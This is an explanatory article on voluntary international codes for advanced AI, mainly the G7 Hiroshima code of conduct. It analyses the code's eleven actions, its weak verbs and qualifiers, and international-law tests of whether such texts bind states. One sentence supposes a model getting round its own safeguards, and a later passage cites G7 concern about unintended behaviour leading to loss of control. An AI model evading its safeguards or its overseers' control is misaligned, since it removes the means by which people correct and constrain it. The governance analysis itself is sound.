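# Voluntary international codes for advanced AI: the G7 code of conduct and similar commitments

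## What these codes are and who issues them

Voluntary international codes for advanced AI set out how developers should build, test and release the most capable AI systems. They are issued by governments, companies or both, and are not legally binding. The best known is the code of conduct that the Group of Seven (G7), an informal club of rich democracies, published in October 2023. Governments have since issued declarations at a series of AI summits, and companies have signed safety pledges alongside them. Non-binding texts far outnumber laws in this field. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) cites one count of more than 600 such programmes and notes that they appeared much faster than legislation.

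These codes mostly cover foundation models, which are large AI models trained on very broad data so that the same model can answer questions, write software, translate or summarise. The chatbot ChatGPT runs on one. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. The G7 code uses the term "advanced AI systems", which covers "the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems" (generative AI produces text, images, sound or other content). The code's text, in Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Documents of Achievement*, gives no threshold of size, cost or capability. *Shaping Global AI Governance*, a 2024 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, suggests that the G7 left the term open so that it could keep up with new systems. But a mid-sized developer cannot tell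 from the text whether the code covers it. The G7 has since used the newer word "frontier" too, and its leaders' statement from the summit at Evian, France, refers to "frontier artificial intelligence models" (G7, 2026).

### Hard law and soft law

Soft law consists of written commitments or standards that are meant to guide conduct but, unlike hard law (treaties, statutes and regulations), create no legal obligations. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists the usual forms of soft law as resolutions, recommendations, codes of conduct and standards.

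The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of 38 mostly wealthy countries, issues both binding and voluntary agreements. According to the notes to its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an OECD Decision legally binds every member that did not abstain when the organisation's council adopted it. An OECD Recommendation has no legal force, but it is a political commitment, and other governments expect those who adhere to it to do their best to carry it out.

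The plainest reason to choose a voluntary code over a treaty is speed. G7 leaders ordered work on generative AI on 20 May 2023 and had a finished code on 30 October, a little over five months later. A treaty takes longer because countries must ratify it after negotiations end, often by a vote in parliament. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, had a draft AI convention ready in March 2024. Eighteen countries and the EU have signed it, but *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) reports that in March 2026 it was still awaiting ratification and bound no one.

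Voluntary codes are also quicker to revise. When generative AI made the OECD's 2019 definition of an AI system look dated, the responsible committee approved new wording on 16 October 2023 and the council adopted it on 8 November. Governments that doubt whether today's rules will suit next year's models have good reason to want a text they can amend this quickly.

Soft law also lets governments with different domestic plans agree to the same text. In 2023 the EU was finishing a binding AI Act that applies across industries, while Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, in CSIS's account, leaned towards rules for particular industries or for powerful foundation models. The G7 (2023) digital ministers dealt with this in their September statement by leaving each jurisdiction free to use legislation, voluntary commitments, other instruments or a mix. The code's wording had to be general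 enough to cover these approaches, and the Government of Japan acknowledges "a certain level of abstraction" in it.

A promise that can be broken with few consequences gives less assurance to the people relying on it, and wording that everyone can accept may require little that the signatories were not already doing. CSIS found that the G7's principles closely matched what its members had already drafted or put in place. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), two legal scholars in Japan, likewise found that the code fit closely with the members' own frameworks. That fit should make it easier to connect the code to national law, but it also makes the five-month timetable seem less impressive. The G7 governments presented the code as a stopgap for developers to follow "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches".

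### The G7 and the OECD

The G7 began in 1975, when France convened six industrial powers at Rambouillet after the first oil crisis. Canada joined a year later. The members are now Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The EU also attends every summit. However, it does not count as one of the seven and never holds the presidency (Malay Mail, 2026).

According to the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2026), the group has "no legal existence, permanent secretariat or official members". It cannot pass a law or fine a company. Its presidency changes hands every January, and the country that holds it hosts the summit, organises the ministers' meetings and provides the resources. Japan held it in 2023, Italy in 2024, Canada in 2025 and France in 2026, and the United States takes over in 2027. A code that began under one government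 therefore depends on later ones to continue it, which they have done so far with varying enthusiasm. The leaders' statement on AI issued under Canada's presidency in 2025 was mainly about getting businesses to adopt AI. The G7 (2026) digital ministers, meeting in Paris in May, only "acknowledge" the process that produced the code, but they commend the revised reporting system that grew out of it.

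The G7's influence comes from its members. Most companies developing advanced AI have their headquarters in a G7 country, as CSIS points out, and G7 leaders can bring those companies to meetings. At Evian in June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined the leaders for a working session, the first time AI company heads had done so, according to Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*. Days earlier, the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its frontier models on national security grounds, and Anthropic had shut them down worldwide. The G7 as a group could never have issued such an order. It also does not include China.

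The G7 has no staff of its own, so it relies on the OECD's. OECD officials drafted the background report for the code in July and August 2023. At a meeting in Italy in March 2024, G7 ministers planned tools for monitoring the code with OECD support, in an annex titled *Advancing the Outcomes of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process (HAIP)*. The result was the reporting framework, a questionnaire through which organisations publish how they apply the code. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page describes the task as monitoring "voluntary adoption" by organisations that choose to implement the code, so the OECD has nothing to monitor when a developer does not take part.

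### The general texts of 2019 and 2021

Two earlier texts cover all kinds of AI. The OECD adopted its Recommendation, usually known as the OECD AI Principles, on 22 May 2019, after an expert group of more than 50 people drafted a first version over four meetings. It was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. According to *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, all 38 OECD members and eight other countries have signed the Recommendation. In June 2019, leaders of the G20, which includes China and India, welcomed principles drawn from it.

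The text has two halves. The first contains five principles for all "AI actors", meaning anyone with an active part in an AI system's life, from the people who design it to those who put it to use:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- respect for law, human rights and democracy, with fairness and privacy counted among these values
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
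- accountability

The second half makes five recommendations to governments, covering research funding, access to data and computing, regulation, preparing workers, and international cooperation. The 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm, and that AI actors should guard against misuse as well as faults in normal use. But phrases such as "appropriate to the context" recur throughout, leaving each actor to judge how much is enough.

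The most concrete legacy of the OECD's voluntary Principles may be their definition of an AI system, which determines whom the EU's binding AI Act covers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the Act uses the OECD's definition.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence on 23 November 2021. UNESCO (2021) recommends that its member states apply the text "on a voluntary basis", through legislation if necessary. It mainly addresses these states, both as users of AI and as lawmakers, but also offers ethical guidance to companies. Under the Recommendation, nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and people should generally not cede life-and-death decisions to it. UNESCO also asks governments to introduce impact assessments covering human rights,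 labour and the environment.

UNESCO has followed up with a method for assessing how ready a country is to apply the text. UNESCO officials quoted in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, say they have worked with nearly 60 countries, largely in Africa, the Caribbean and Latin America. Most of this work is far from where companies train frontier models. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* describes the Recommendation as the only international AI document that all recognised countries agreed by consensus. This slightly overstates the agreement, because the United States, home to most of the leading developers, was not a UNESCO member in 2021.

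### From ChatGPT to the Hiroshima AI Process

Neither text contained provisions specific to the few companies building the most capable models. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made that gap hard to ignore. By the end of April 2023, the G7's digital ministers had met in Takasaki, Japan, and adopted a statement on "responsible AI" and an action plan, which The Spokesman-Review linked to the technology's rapid development. Gulf Today's *G7 calls for responsible use of generative artificial intelligence* (2023) described governments under pressure to move quickly, in a week when OpenAI's chief executive told US lawmakers that regulation was essential.

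On 20 May the G7 leaders, meeting in Hiroshima, told their ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI Process. In their communiqué, they asked for discussions on generative AI by the end of the year and suggested governance, copyright, transparency, disinformation and responsible use as topics, but did not mention a code of conduct. In September the ministers called a code for developers "one of the most urgent priorities for global society" and listed ten possible principles. The final list added an eleventh, on training data, personal data and intellectual property, which the ministers had left open in September.

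The G7 (2023) leaders welcomed the principles and the code on 30 October and called on developers to commit to them. On 1 December the G7 (2023) digital ministers endorsed the complete package, the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework. It has four parts:

1. The OECD's report on generative AI, which identifies the risks and opportunities that G7 members considered most pressing.
2. The International Guiding Principles. Eleven apply to developers of advanced AI systems; in December the ministers extended these to all AI actors, where relevant, and added a twelfth on responsible use.
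3. The International Code of Conduct, which turns the eleven principles into more detailed actions for developers.
4. Project-based cooperation, such as joint work on countering disinformation.

### Three kinds of commitment

Voluntary AI texts differ in who makes the commitments and who receives them. In the OECD and UNESCO Recommendations, and in most summit declarations, states make commitments to other states. These texts may describe companies' work, but they commit only governments. In other texts, companies make commitments to governments, as seven American AI companies did when they gave safety commitments to the White House in July 2023. Governments and companies sign some texts together. The Christchurch Call of 2019, for example, which covers terrorist content online rather than AI, lists separate tasks for governments and technology companies.

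Only governments wrote and adopted the G7 code, but its actions are for developers, so a developer that endorses it is making a promise to governments. The governments took on one task themselves in the same text, to develop proposals for monitoring.

### Dates, 2019 to 2026

The dates below for the G7 follow-up meetings come from *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline kept by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group. The dates for the United Nations and regional texts come from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*.

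- **22 May 2019:** The OECD adopts its AI Principles.
- **23 November 2021:** UNESCO adopts its Recommendation on AI ethics.
- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **20 May 2023:** G7 leaders launch the Hiroshima AI Process.
- **21 July 2023:** Seven AI companies make voluntary commitments to the White House.
- **30 October 2023:** G7 leaders publish the guiding principles and the code of conduct.
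- **1–2 November 2023:** The first AI summit, in Britain, produces the Bletchley Declaration.
- **1 December 2023:** G7 ministers endorse the Comprehensive Policy Framework.
- **February 2024:** The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) issues its AI governance guide.
- **15 March 2024:** G7 ministers, in the Trento declaration, call for tools to monitor the code.
- **2 May 2024:** Japan launches the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group of supporting countries.
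- **3 May 2024:** The OECD revises its AI Principles.
- **21 May 2024:** Companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit.
- **July 2024:** The African Union adopts its Continental AI Strategy.
- **1 August 2024:** The EU AI Act enters into force.
- **5 September 2024:** The Council of Europe opens its AI convention for signature.
- **22 September 2024:** UN members adopt the Global Digital Compact.
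- **7 February 2025:** The OECD opens the reporting framework for the G7 code.
- **10–11 February 2025:** France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris.
- **17 June 2025:** G7 leaders in Canada issue a statement on AI for Prosperity.
- **10 July 2025:** The EU publishes its code of practice for general-purpose AI.
- **26 August 2025:** The UN General Assembly creates a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI.
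- **February 2026:** India hosts the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.
- **16 March 2026:** The Friends Group, now 66 countries and regions, announces an action plan.
- **29 May 2026:** G7 digital ministers commend the revised reporting framework.
- **15–17 June 2026:** G7 leaders discuss frontier models with AI company heads at Evian.

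## What the G7 code asks developers to do

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is eight pages long. It has a preamble on who the code is for and how to apply it, then eleven numbered actions. Each action has a one-sentence heading and some explanation. The explanations contain most of the detail, including the hazards developers should test for and most of what they should publish.

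According to the preamble, developers should follow the actions "in line with a risk-based approach" and "in a manner that is commensurate to the risks". This applies to everything that follows in the code, so the more dangerous a system is, the more its developer should do. But the code has no scale of risk and appoints nobody to apply one, so each developer decides how dangerous its own system is.

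### The code and the two sets of principles

The code grew out of a shorter document released the same day, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*. Its eleven principles have almost the same headings as the code's eleven actions, and much of the same explanation. The code mostly adds instructions. For example, it lists hazards to test for, where principle 1 only asks for testing, and it suggests what to put in the public reports that principle 3 asks for.

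The code changes the wording of the principles in a few places. Principle 11 says that "appropriate transparency of training datasets should also be supported", but in the code, transparency is only one of several measures that a developer "could" take. The principles also tell organisations not to develop systems in ways that "enable criminal misuse", while the code says "promote criminal misuse". The code's wording rules out much less, since almost any general-purpose model could enable some crime and hardly any developer sets out to promote one. The code is stronger on governments, telling states to "ensure" full respect for human rights, where the principles tell them to "promote" it.

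The December version, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors*, lists the eleven headings without explanations. They apply "when and as relevant and appropriate", since only developers can carry out some parts. For example, a hospital that uses a chatbot can watch for misuse but cannot secure a model that runs on another company's servers. Under an added twelfth principle, all AI actors should improve their own digital literacy and, where appropriate, other people's, and are encouraged to share information about new risks.

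When the G7 digital ministers endorsed the package that month, they noted that people who use open-source advanced AI "are not exempt" from the relevant principles. They "encourage" AI actors in general to follow the principles but "call on" developers to commit to the code, and they planned a website listing the organisations that did so. The code is therefore the relevant document for a company that trains advanced models. A company that only uses such models can start with the twelve principles.

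### Testing before release and monitoring after it

Under Action 1, the longest, a developer should identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, testing at several points and especially before release. The tests should combine several methods, such as red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. Some tests should be internal and others external and independent. The developer should also test in secure environments, keep technical documentation up to date and try to make datasets, processes and decisions traceable, which helps people find the source of a fault.

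The code names seven groups of risks for these tests:

- **Weapons:** chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including systems that make it easier for people outside governments to develop or obtain such weapons.
- **Cyberattacks:** systems that help people find and exploit weaknesses in software. The code adds that the same abilities can be useful for defence and "might be appropriate to include".
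- **Health and safety:** the effects of systems interacting and using tools, including control of physical equipment and interference with critical infrastructure.
- **Self-replication:** models that make copies of themselves or train other models.
- **Harm to individuals and communities:** bias, discrimination and breaches of the law, including privacy law.
- **Threats to democratic values and human rights:** for example, help with disinformation.
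- **Chain reactions:** a single event whose effects spread to a whole city, field of activity or community.

This is a broad list for 2023, and it includes both discrimination and bioweapons without ranking them. However, developers only "commit to devote attention" to these risks, and only "as appropriate". The code does not specify how much help with a weapon is too much, or what test result should stop a release. Systems should not pose "unreasonable risks", but the developer decides what is reasonable. The code does not define "independent", so a firm that the developer chooses and pays might count. Nor does it specify how much access outside testers should get.

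Action 2 asks developers to watch for vulnerabilities, incidents, new risks and misuse after release, and to act on what they find. The code encourages them to keep records of reported incidents and to consider helping outsiders report flaws, for instance by paying "bounties" to people who find them. The code does not define an incident or set a deadline for fixing problems.

### Reporting, sharing and governance

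Under action 3, a developer should publish a transparency report for every "significant" new release, though the code does not specify which releases are significant. The suggested contents are the developer's safety and human rights evaluations, the model's abilities and limits, its likely effects on society, and red-teaming results. Deployers (organisations that put a model to use) and users should be able to understand the report. In an action plan from the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026), Google pointed to its model cards (structured descriptions of its models), and Anthropic to a website with similar documents and safety results.

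Red-teaming results in these reports should help show a model's "fitness for moving beyond the development stage". This is the closest the code comes to a test that a model must pass before release, but the code sets no threshold for passing.

Under Action 4, developers should share evaluation reports and information about security and safety risks, dangerous capabilities (intended or not) and attempts to get round safeguards with others, including other developers, governments, researchers and civil society groups. They should also join or set up bodies that develop common standards and tools. But there is no common form or deadline for reports, and no named office to receive them. Developers should also protect intellectual property when they share information, and a company could use that as a reason to withhold the most useful details.

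The wording on safeguards also looks dated. It refers to attempts "by AI actors", meaning people and organisations, to get round safeguards, so a model that gets round its own would have to come under "unintended capabilities" instead.

Under action 5, developers should write down how they govern AI and manage risk, publish those policies, update them regularly and train staff to follow them. They should also disclose, where appropriate, privacy policies covering personal data, user prompts and system outputs. Anthropic, for example, told the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group that it publishes a policy on scaling up its models responsibly and reports on how it applies the policy. The code leaves the content of such policies almost entirely to the developer, so a company could publish one without stating the conditions under which it would stop training or delay a release.

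### Security and content provenance

Action 6 is mostly about protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's controls. Developers should store and work with the weights in a suitably secure place, limit who has access, assess their cybersecurity risks and review their defences regularly. They should also have a process for managing vulnerabilities and a "robust" programme to detect threats from their own staff.

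The programme against insider threats should match the protection that the developer gives its "most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets". This standard is more useful than "appropriate" because a company already knows how it guards its secrets. But a company that guards them carelessly can meet the standard with equally careless security, because the code does not specify what type of attacker the defences should withstand. The code also aims to prevent "unsanctioned" release of weights, which leaves a developer free to publish them on purpose.

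Under Action 7, developers should help people recognise AI-generated content. They can use a watermark, which is a signal hidden in the content that software can detect, or attach provenance data to a file. This data should identify the service or model that made the content but need not identify the user. In the Friends Group plan, Adobe offered to run a seminar on one such provenance system, Content Credentials. Developers should also try to build tools that let anyone check whether content came from their system, and the code encourages labels that tell people when they are dealing with AI. All the provenance work applies only "where technically feasible". The code does not specify how often a detection tool may be wrong or whether a watermark has to survive cropping or editing.

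### Research, global challenges and standards

Under action 8, developers "commit" to research safety, security and trustworthiness and to invest in tools that reduce risk. The research topics include democratic values, human rights, the protection of children, privacy, bias and disinformation. Developers should also manage environmental and climate effects. The heading uses the word "prioritize", but the code does not specify what budget, share of staff or amount of computing power would count as a priority, so a developer with one safety researcher and another with several hundred could both claim to comply.

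Unlike the other actions, Action 9 concerns what AI is used for. It asks developers to prioritise systems that address "the world's greatest challenges", including climate, health and education. It also asks them to support digital literacy and work with community groups to choose problems. Almost any large AI company could probably point to a health project or a training course. The action may encourage useful work, but following it shows very little about whether a company's models are safe.

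Action 10 encourages developers to help write technical standards and, where appropriate, to use them. These standards cover matters such as watermarking, test methods, cybersecurity and public reporting. The code does not name any standard or standards body, or set a deadline for adopting a standard. If good standards appear, this action could fill many of the gaps in the other ten, because "appropriate" security is much easier to judge against a detailed specification.

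### Data, privacy and copyright

Action 11 encourages developers to manage the quality of their training data to limit harmful bias. Appropriate measures "could" include transparency, training methods that protect privacy, and testing or further training to stop a system from revealing confidential information. The action also encourages safeguards that respect privacy and intellectual property, including copyright.

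Ministers had left this topic open in September 2023, and the final code asks little of developers on it. They do not have to publish a list of their training data, and the code does not settle whether they need permission to train on copyrighted books or pictures. The firmest sentence in the action is that organisations "should also comply with applicable legal frameworks", which they are already obliged to do.

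### Systems that developers should not build, and human rights

The preamble also contains the closest thing the code has to a prohibition, describing some conduct as "not acceptable". Organisations "should not develop or deploy" a system in a way that weakens democratic values, particularly harms people or communities, helps terrorists, promotes criminal misuse or creates "substantial risks" to safety, security or human rights.

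Despite its strong language, this passage concerns how systems are developed and deployed and does not ban any particular kind of system. The same model might be acceptable with good safeguards and unacceptable without them. The code does not define when a risk becomes "substantial", specify who decides, or tell a developer what to do with a system that turns out to be unacceptable. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, says the G7 code "prohibits" harmful applications, but that is stronger than the code's "should not", and the code describes itself as voluntary guidance.

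Most of the rights language is also in the preamble. Organisations should uphold human rights, democracy, the rule of law, due process, fairness, non-discrimination, diversity and "human-centricity". Companies' activities should be in line with two older voluntary standards, the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights and the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises. The only "must" in the code applies to governments and refers to obligations they already had: "States must abide by their obligations under international human rights law".

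None of the eleven headings mentions human rights, but the explanations of three actions do. Action 1 raises them in its list of hazards, action 3 suggests that transparency reports cover them, and action 8 includes them among its research topics. Action 11 deals with privacy. The provision in action 3 is the most practical because readers can check whether a published report discusses human rights. The code gives people harmed by AI systems no way to complain or seek redress, and some critics consider its protection of rights too weak.

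### Reading the verbs and qualifiers

How much a developer has promised depends heavily on the code's wording. The strongest verb it applies to organisations is "commit", in actions 1 and 8. Action 6 uses the noun, in "a commitment to have in place a vulnerability management process", and action 5 uses "are expected to". Most of the remaining provisions use "should", and others use the weaker "should endeavor", "are encouraged to" and "could". Actions 10 and 11 consist almost entirely of encouragement. The word "appropriate" occurs more than 30 times in the eleven actions.

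But a strong verb does not guarantee that anyone can check whether a company kept its promise, and Actions 2 and 3 show why. The tables below split each action into parts and list each part's verb, its qualifier, and what someone outside the company could find out about it.

**Action 2: monitoring after release**

| What the developer would do | Verb | Qualifier | Could an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|---|
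| Use systems as intended and monitor for flaws, incidents and misuse | "should" | "as and when appropriate commensurate to the level of risk" | No. The monitoring happens inside the company, which also judges the level of risk |
| Act on what it finds | "should" | "appropriate action" | Sometimes. A public fix is visible, but the code does not define a sufficient one |
| Help outsiders find and report flaws, for example with bounties | "are encouraged to consider" | "for example" | Yes, whether a scheme exists. But a company without one may still have considered it |
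| Keep records of reported incidents | "are further encouraged" | "appropriate documentation" | No, unless the company publishes them |
| Make channels for reporting flaws accessible to many kinds of people | "should" | "where appropriate" | Mostly. Anyone can look for the channel and try it |

**Action 3: public reporting**

| What the developer would do | Verb | Qualifier | Could an outsider check? |
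|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report for new releases | "should" | "significant"; "meaningful information" | Yes, whether a report exists. The company decides which releases are significant |
| Keep reports up to date | "should" | "as appropriate" | Largely, by comparing the report with later changes to the model |
| Cover evaluations, limits, social effects and red-teaming results | "should" | "for example" | Yes, whether each topic is there. Accuracy is much harder to check without testing the model |
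| Make reports clear to deployers and users | "should" | "sufficiently"; "as appropriate and relevant" | Partly. Readers can try to use the report, but there is no agreed test of clarity |
| Base reports on good internal documentation | "should" | "robust" | No, unless the company opens its files |

Actions 2 and 3 both use mainly "should", but action 3 is much easier to check because companies that follow it publish a document. Action 2 mostly involves work inside the company. An outsider can look for a reporting channel and use it to report a real flaw, but a slow reply would not show whether the company's own monitoring was poor.

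The qualifiers cause a different problem. Suppose a developer updates its chatbot and publishes no report. An outsider can quickly establish both facts, but if the developer replies that the update was not significant, the outsider has no definition to use in disputing that. A clause such as "for every model with a new version number, before public release" would make clear when a report is due. It would also give developers a reason to avoid new version numbers, so a drafter would have to choose the trigger with care.

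Some vagueness is useful because the code applies to universities as well as large companies, and a rule that suits one may be unreasonable for the other. The word "commensurate" lets a small laboratory do less when its system poses less risk. But the code does not ask developers to explain how they decided what was commensurate. If they had to publish their reasons, outsiders could at least challenge them.

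### Has the text changed since 2023?

The code calls itself a "living document" that "will be reviewed and updated as necessary", including through consultation with interested groups. G7 leaders repeated this promise in their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), and their digital ministers did so in December.

There is no sign that the G7 has changed the wording of the eleven actions since 2023. The version on the website of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications has the original wording, and AGORA gives 30 October 2023 as the code's only date. The Friends Group's March 2026 plan includes workshops, training and comparisons with other frameworks, but no revision of the code. In November 2026, *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026) still linked to the 2023 text and counted eleven actions.

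The OECD did update the reporting questionnaire in 2026, partly to reflect the growing use of AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. The G7 (2025) ministers had recognised the questionnaire's role in building users' trust. Changing it was probably easier than asking seven governments and the EU to reopen an agreed text. But a new question about agents does not add an action on them to the code, which still never uses the word "agent".

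The G7's concerns have also changed. Its digital ministers discussed frontier models again on 20 October 2026. According to the Japanese news report *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), the chair's statement named unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control over AI. The code's list of hazards includes self-replication, which is related, but not loss of control itself. The statement also named three international and European standards organisations whose work could help, while action 10 names none. But the ministers also discussed measures to identify, assess and reduce risks at every stage of development, including before release, and these are close to action 1.

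The ministers also considered a dedicated high-level group to coordinate the G7's work on frontier models but did not decide to create one. 春夏冬 reports no plan to amend the code. The G7 promised to review the code but set no date, named no body to carry out the review and listed no event that would trigger it, so it can leave the text unchanged indefinitely without breaking that promise.

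## Working out whether a text binds anyone

Governments issue AI texts as codes, declarations, statements and calls, but the title does not settle whether a text is legally binding. International law determines whether the governments have bound themselves, while national law determines whether anyone can hold a company to its promises.

### The test for a treaty

For governments, the starting point is the International Law Commission's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 treaty that sets the rules for other treaties. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is "governed by international law". The agreement may consist of several documents and can have any name, so a memorandum or an exchange of letters can be a treaty.

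The hard part of the definition is "governed by international law". In practice, lawyers ask whether the governments intended to create legal rights and obligations. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, is now preparing guidance on agreements that lack this intention. Santalova's *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants* sets out five draft conclusions that the commission provisionally adopted in 2026. Under the fifth, an express statement that an agreement is not legally binding is "normally sufficient" to show what the participants intended. Without such a statement, lawyers have to weigh the other evidence as a whole.

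The commission will only discuss what counts as evidence in 2027, so there is no official checklist yet. In the meantime, someone with a text in hand can work through these steps:

1. Check who is making the promise. If only companies are, the text cannot be a treaty, and national law is the place to look.
2. Search for a sentence on legal status, such as "this declaration is not legally binding".
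3. Read the verbs and their subjects. "Shall", "agree" and "undertake" usually point to an obligation, while "should", "intend" and "welcome" usually do not.
4. Turn to the end of the text. Treaties normally have clauses on signature, ratification, entry into force and withdrawal, as the Council of Europe's AI convention does.
5. Find out whether anyone has registered the text with the UN, as the UN Charter requires for treaties.
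6. Look at what the governments said before they agreed the text, who had authority to agree it, and how they behaved afterwards.

Fife, who chaired the committee that drafted the conclusions, writes in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (2026) that no single sign is enough to show whether a text is binding. An agreement might contain a non-binding clause and also a procedure for settling disputes, which would make little sense if there were no obligations. Silence on legal status doesn't make a text binding either. A text can also be partly binding, as in Santalova's example of the Yaoundé Code of Conduct, which is expressly non-binding except for one provision.

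### A communiqué, some minutes and a press conference

Three judgments of the International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states, show how these signs work in practice.

In *Aegean Sea*, Greece asked the International Court of Justice (1978) to rule on its dispute with Turkey over rights to the seabed. The court can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Greece relied partly on a joint communiqué that the two prime ministers had given to the press in Brussels in May 1975. Nobody had signed or initialled it, and Turkey considered it evident that a communiqué was not an agreement under international law. The court knew of no rule that prevented a communiqué from being one. Whether this one was depended on its "actual terms" and the circumstances in which the prime ministers had drawn it up.

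The communiqué's wording gave Greece a reasonable argument, because it said the prime ministers had "decided" that the court should resolve the seabed question. But Turkey had said for months that the two countries should first negotiate a special agreement defining the dispute. The communiqué also brought forward a meeting of experts, which was hard to reconcile with an unconditional promise to go to court. Until it filed the case, Greece had never claimed that the communiqué gave it a right to sue alone. The court therefore found that the communiqué was not an immediate commitment to accept the court's jurisdiction, and left open whether it had any other effect.

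In *Qatar v. Bahrain*, the International Court of Justice (1994) reached the opposite result on a document that sounds even less like a treaty. The foreign ministers of Bahrain, Qatar and Saudi Arabia had signed the minutes of a meeting in December 1990. The minutes reaffirmed earlier commitments, gave the Saudi king until May 1991 to resolve a territorial dispute, and provided for the case to go to the court after that. Bahrain's foreign minister said he had never thought he was signing a legally binding agreement, and that his country's constitution would not have allowed him to.

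The court saw no need to consider what either minister had intended. They had signed a text that listed commitments accepted by their governments, and Bahrain's minister could not later describe it as a mere political understanding. Unlike earlier minutes in the same dispute, which only recorded discussions, these minutes created rights and obligations. Lawyers therefore look mainly for the intention shown in the text, and a negotiator who wants a text to be non-binding should write that into it.

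Bahrain also pointed out that Qatar had waited six months before applying to register the minutes with the UN. The court replied that an agreement is valid even if it is registered late or never. An unregistered treaty still binds a state, though the state cannot rely on it before UN bodies. Registration is good evidence that at least one government considered a text a treaty, but a lack of registration is only weak evidence that the text is not one.

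A government can also bind itself without any agreement. In *Nuclear Tests*, Australia asked the International Court of Justice (1974) to stop France from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. In June 1974, while the case was under way, the French president's office announced that France would be able to move its tests underground after that summer. A French note to New Zealand added that the summer's atmospheric tests would be the last "in the normal course of events". In July the president told a press conference that this round of atmospheric tests would be the last. In September the foreign minister told the UN General Assembly that France had taken steps to continue its programme underground the following year. The next day Australia's attorney-general told the Senate that this fell "far short" of a commitment to end atmospheric tests. In October the French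 defence minister said that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975, and agreed that he had left out the words "in the normal course of events".

The court considered the French statements together and held that France had bound itself. A public declaration, written or spoken, binds the state making it if that state intends to be bound, even if no other state replies or gives anything in return. But because such declarations limit a state's freedom to act, courts should interpret them narrowly.

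The International Law Commission (2006) later turned this case law into ten guiding principles. A declaration creates obligations only if it is "stated in clear and specific terms", and the speaker must have authority to bind the state. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers have that authority because of their office. Other ministers may have it within their own field, if the state has authorised them. A state cannot withdraw a binding declaration arbitrarily, particularly if others have relied on it.

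The commission also noted two cases from 1986 in which the court found no sign of a legal undertaking in the declarations it examined. *Nuclear Tests* is therefore a poor basis for treating every ministerial speech as law. But a president's televised promise that the state would never let an AI system launch a nuclear weapon might bind that state more firmly than a long declaration that 30 governments spent months negotiating.

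### Applying the tests to two AI texts

The G7 code fails almost every step of the treaty test. The G7 describes it as "voluntary guidance" for organisations, and nearly all its actions are for developers, which cannot be parties to a treaty in the convention's sense. It has no clauses on signature, ratification, entry into force, withdrawal or disputes. The verbs in the G7 leaders' accompanying statement, "welcome" and "call on", are no more binding.

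Two sentences in the code concern governments. In one, the G7 members "commit to develop proposals" for monitoring tools. A court would be very unlikely to find a legal obligation in this sentence, even though "commit" is a strong verb and the heads of government who issued the code had authority to bind their states. The sentence sets no deadline and does not specify what the proposals should contain, and the code's stated purpose is to give voluntary guidance. The other sentence contains the code's only "must" and concerns human rights obligations that states already have. As members of the International Law Commission noted in 2026, a non-binding agreement can mention existing obligations without creating new ones.

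The code offers organisations "voluntary guidance" but does not state the legal position of the governments. It is still clear that the code does not bind them, but anyone drafting a similar text could remove the doubt by adding that the text creates no rights or obligations under international law.

The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 is a harder case because governments are speaking about their own conduct. Its supporters include China as well as the G7 members, and Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, count 29 countries and regions. The declaration has no clause on its legal status. Its participants "resolve" to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and to continue a global dialogue, and "resolve" could be read as expressing an obligation.

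The rest of the text suggests that the declaration is not binding. It ends with a list of the countries represented, and has no signature or ratification clause. It allows countries to take different approaches according to their circumstances and laws. No country commits to testing a particular model, spending a particular sum or passing a law by a given date, so even a sympathetic judge would struggle to say what would count as a breach. As in the Brussels communiqué, some verbs sound firm, but the governments left the substance for later meetings.

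Both texts have some legal relevance. Under the commission's 2026 draft, a non-binding agreement creates no obligations "as such", but it may still help a court interpret a treaty. Fife adds that it may also have effects in national law.

### How much political weight each form carries

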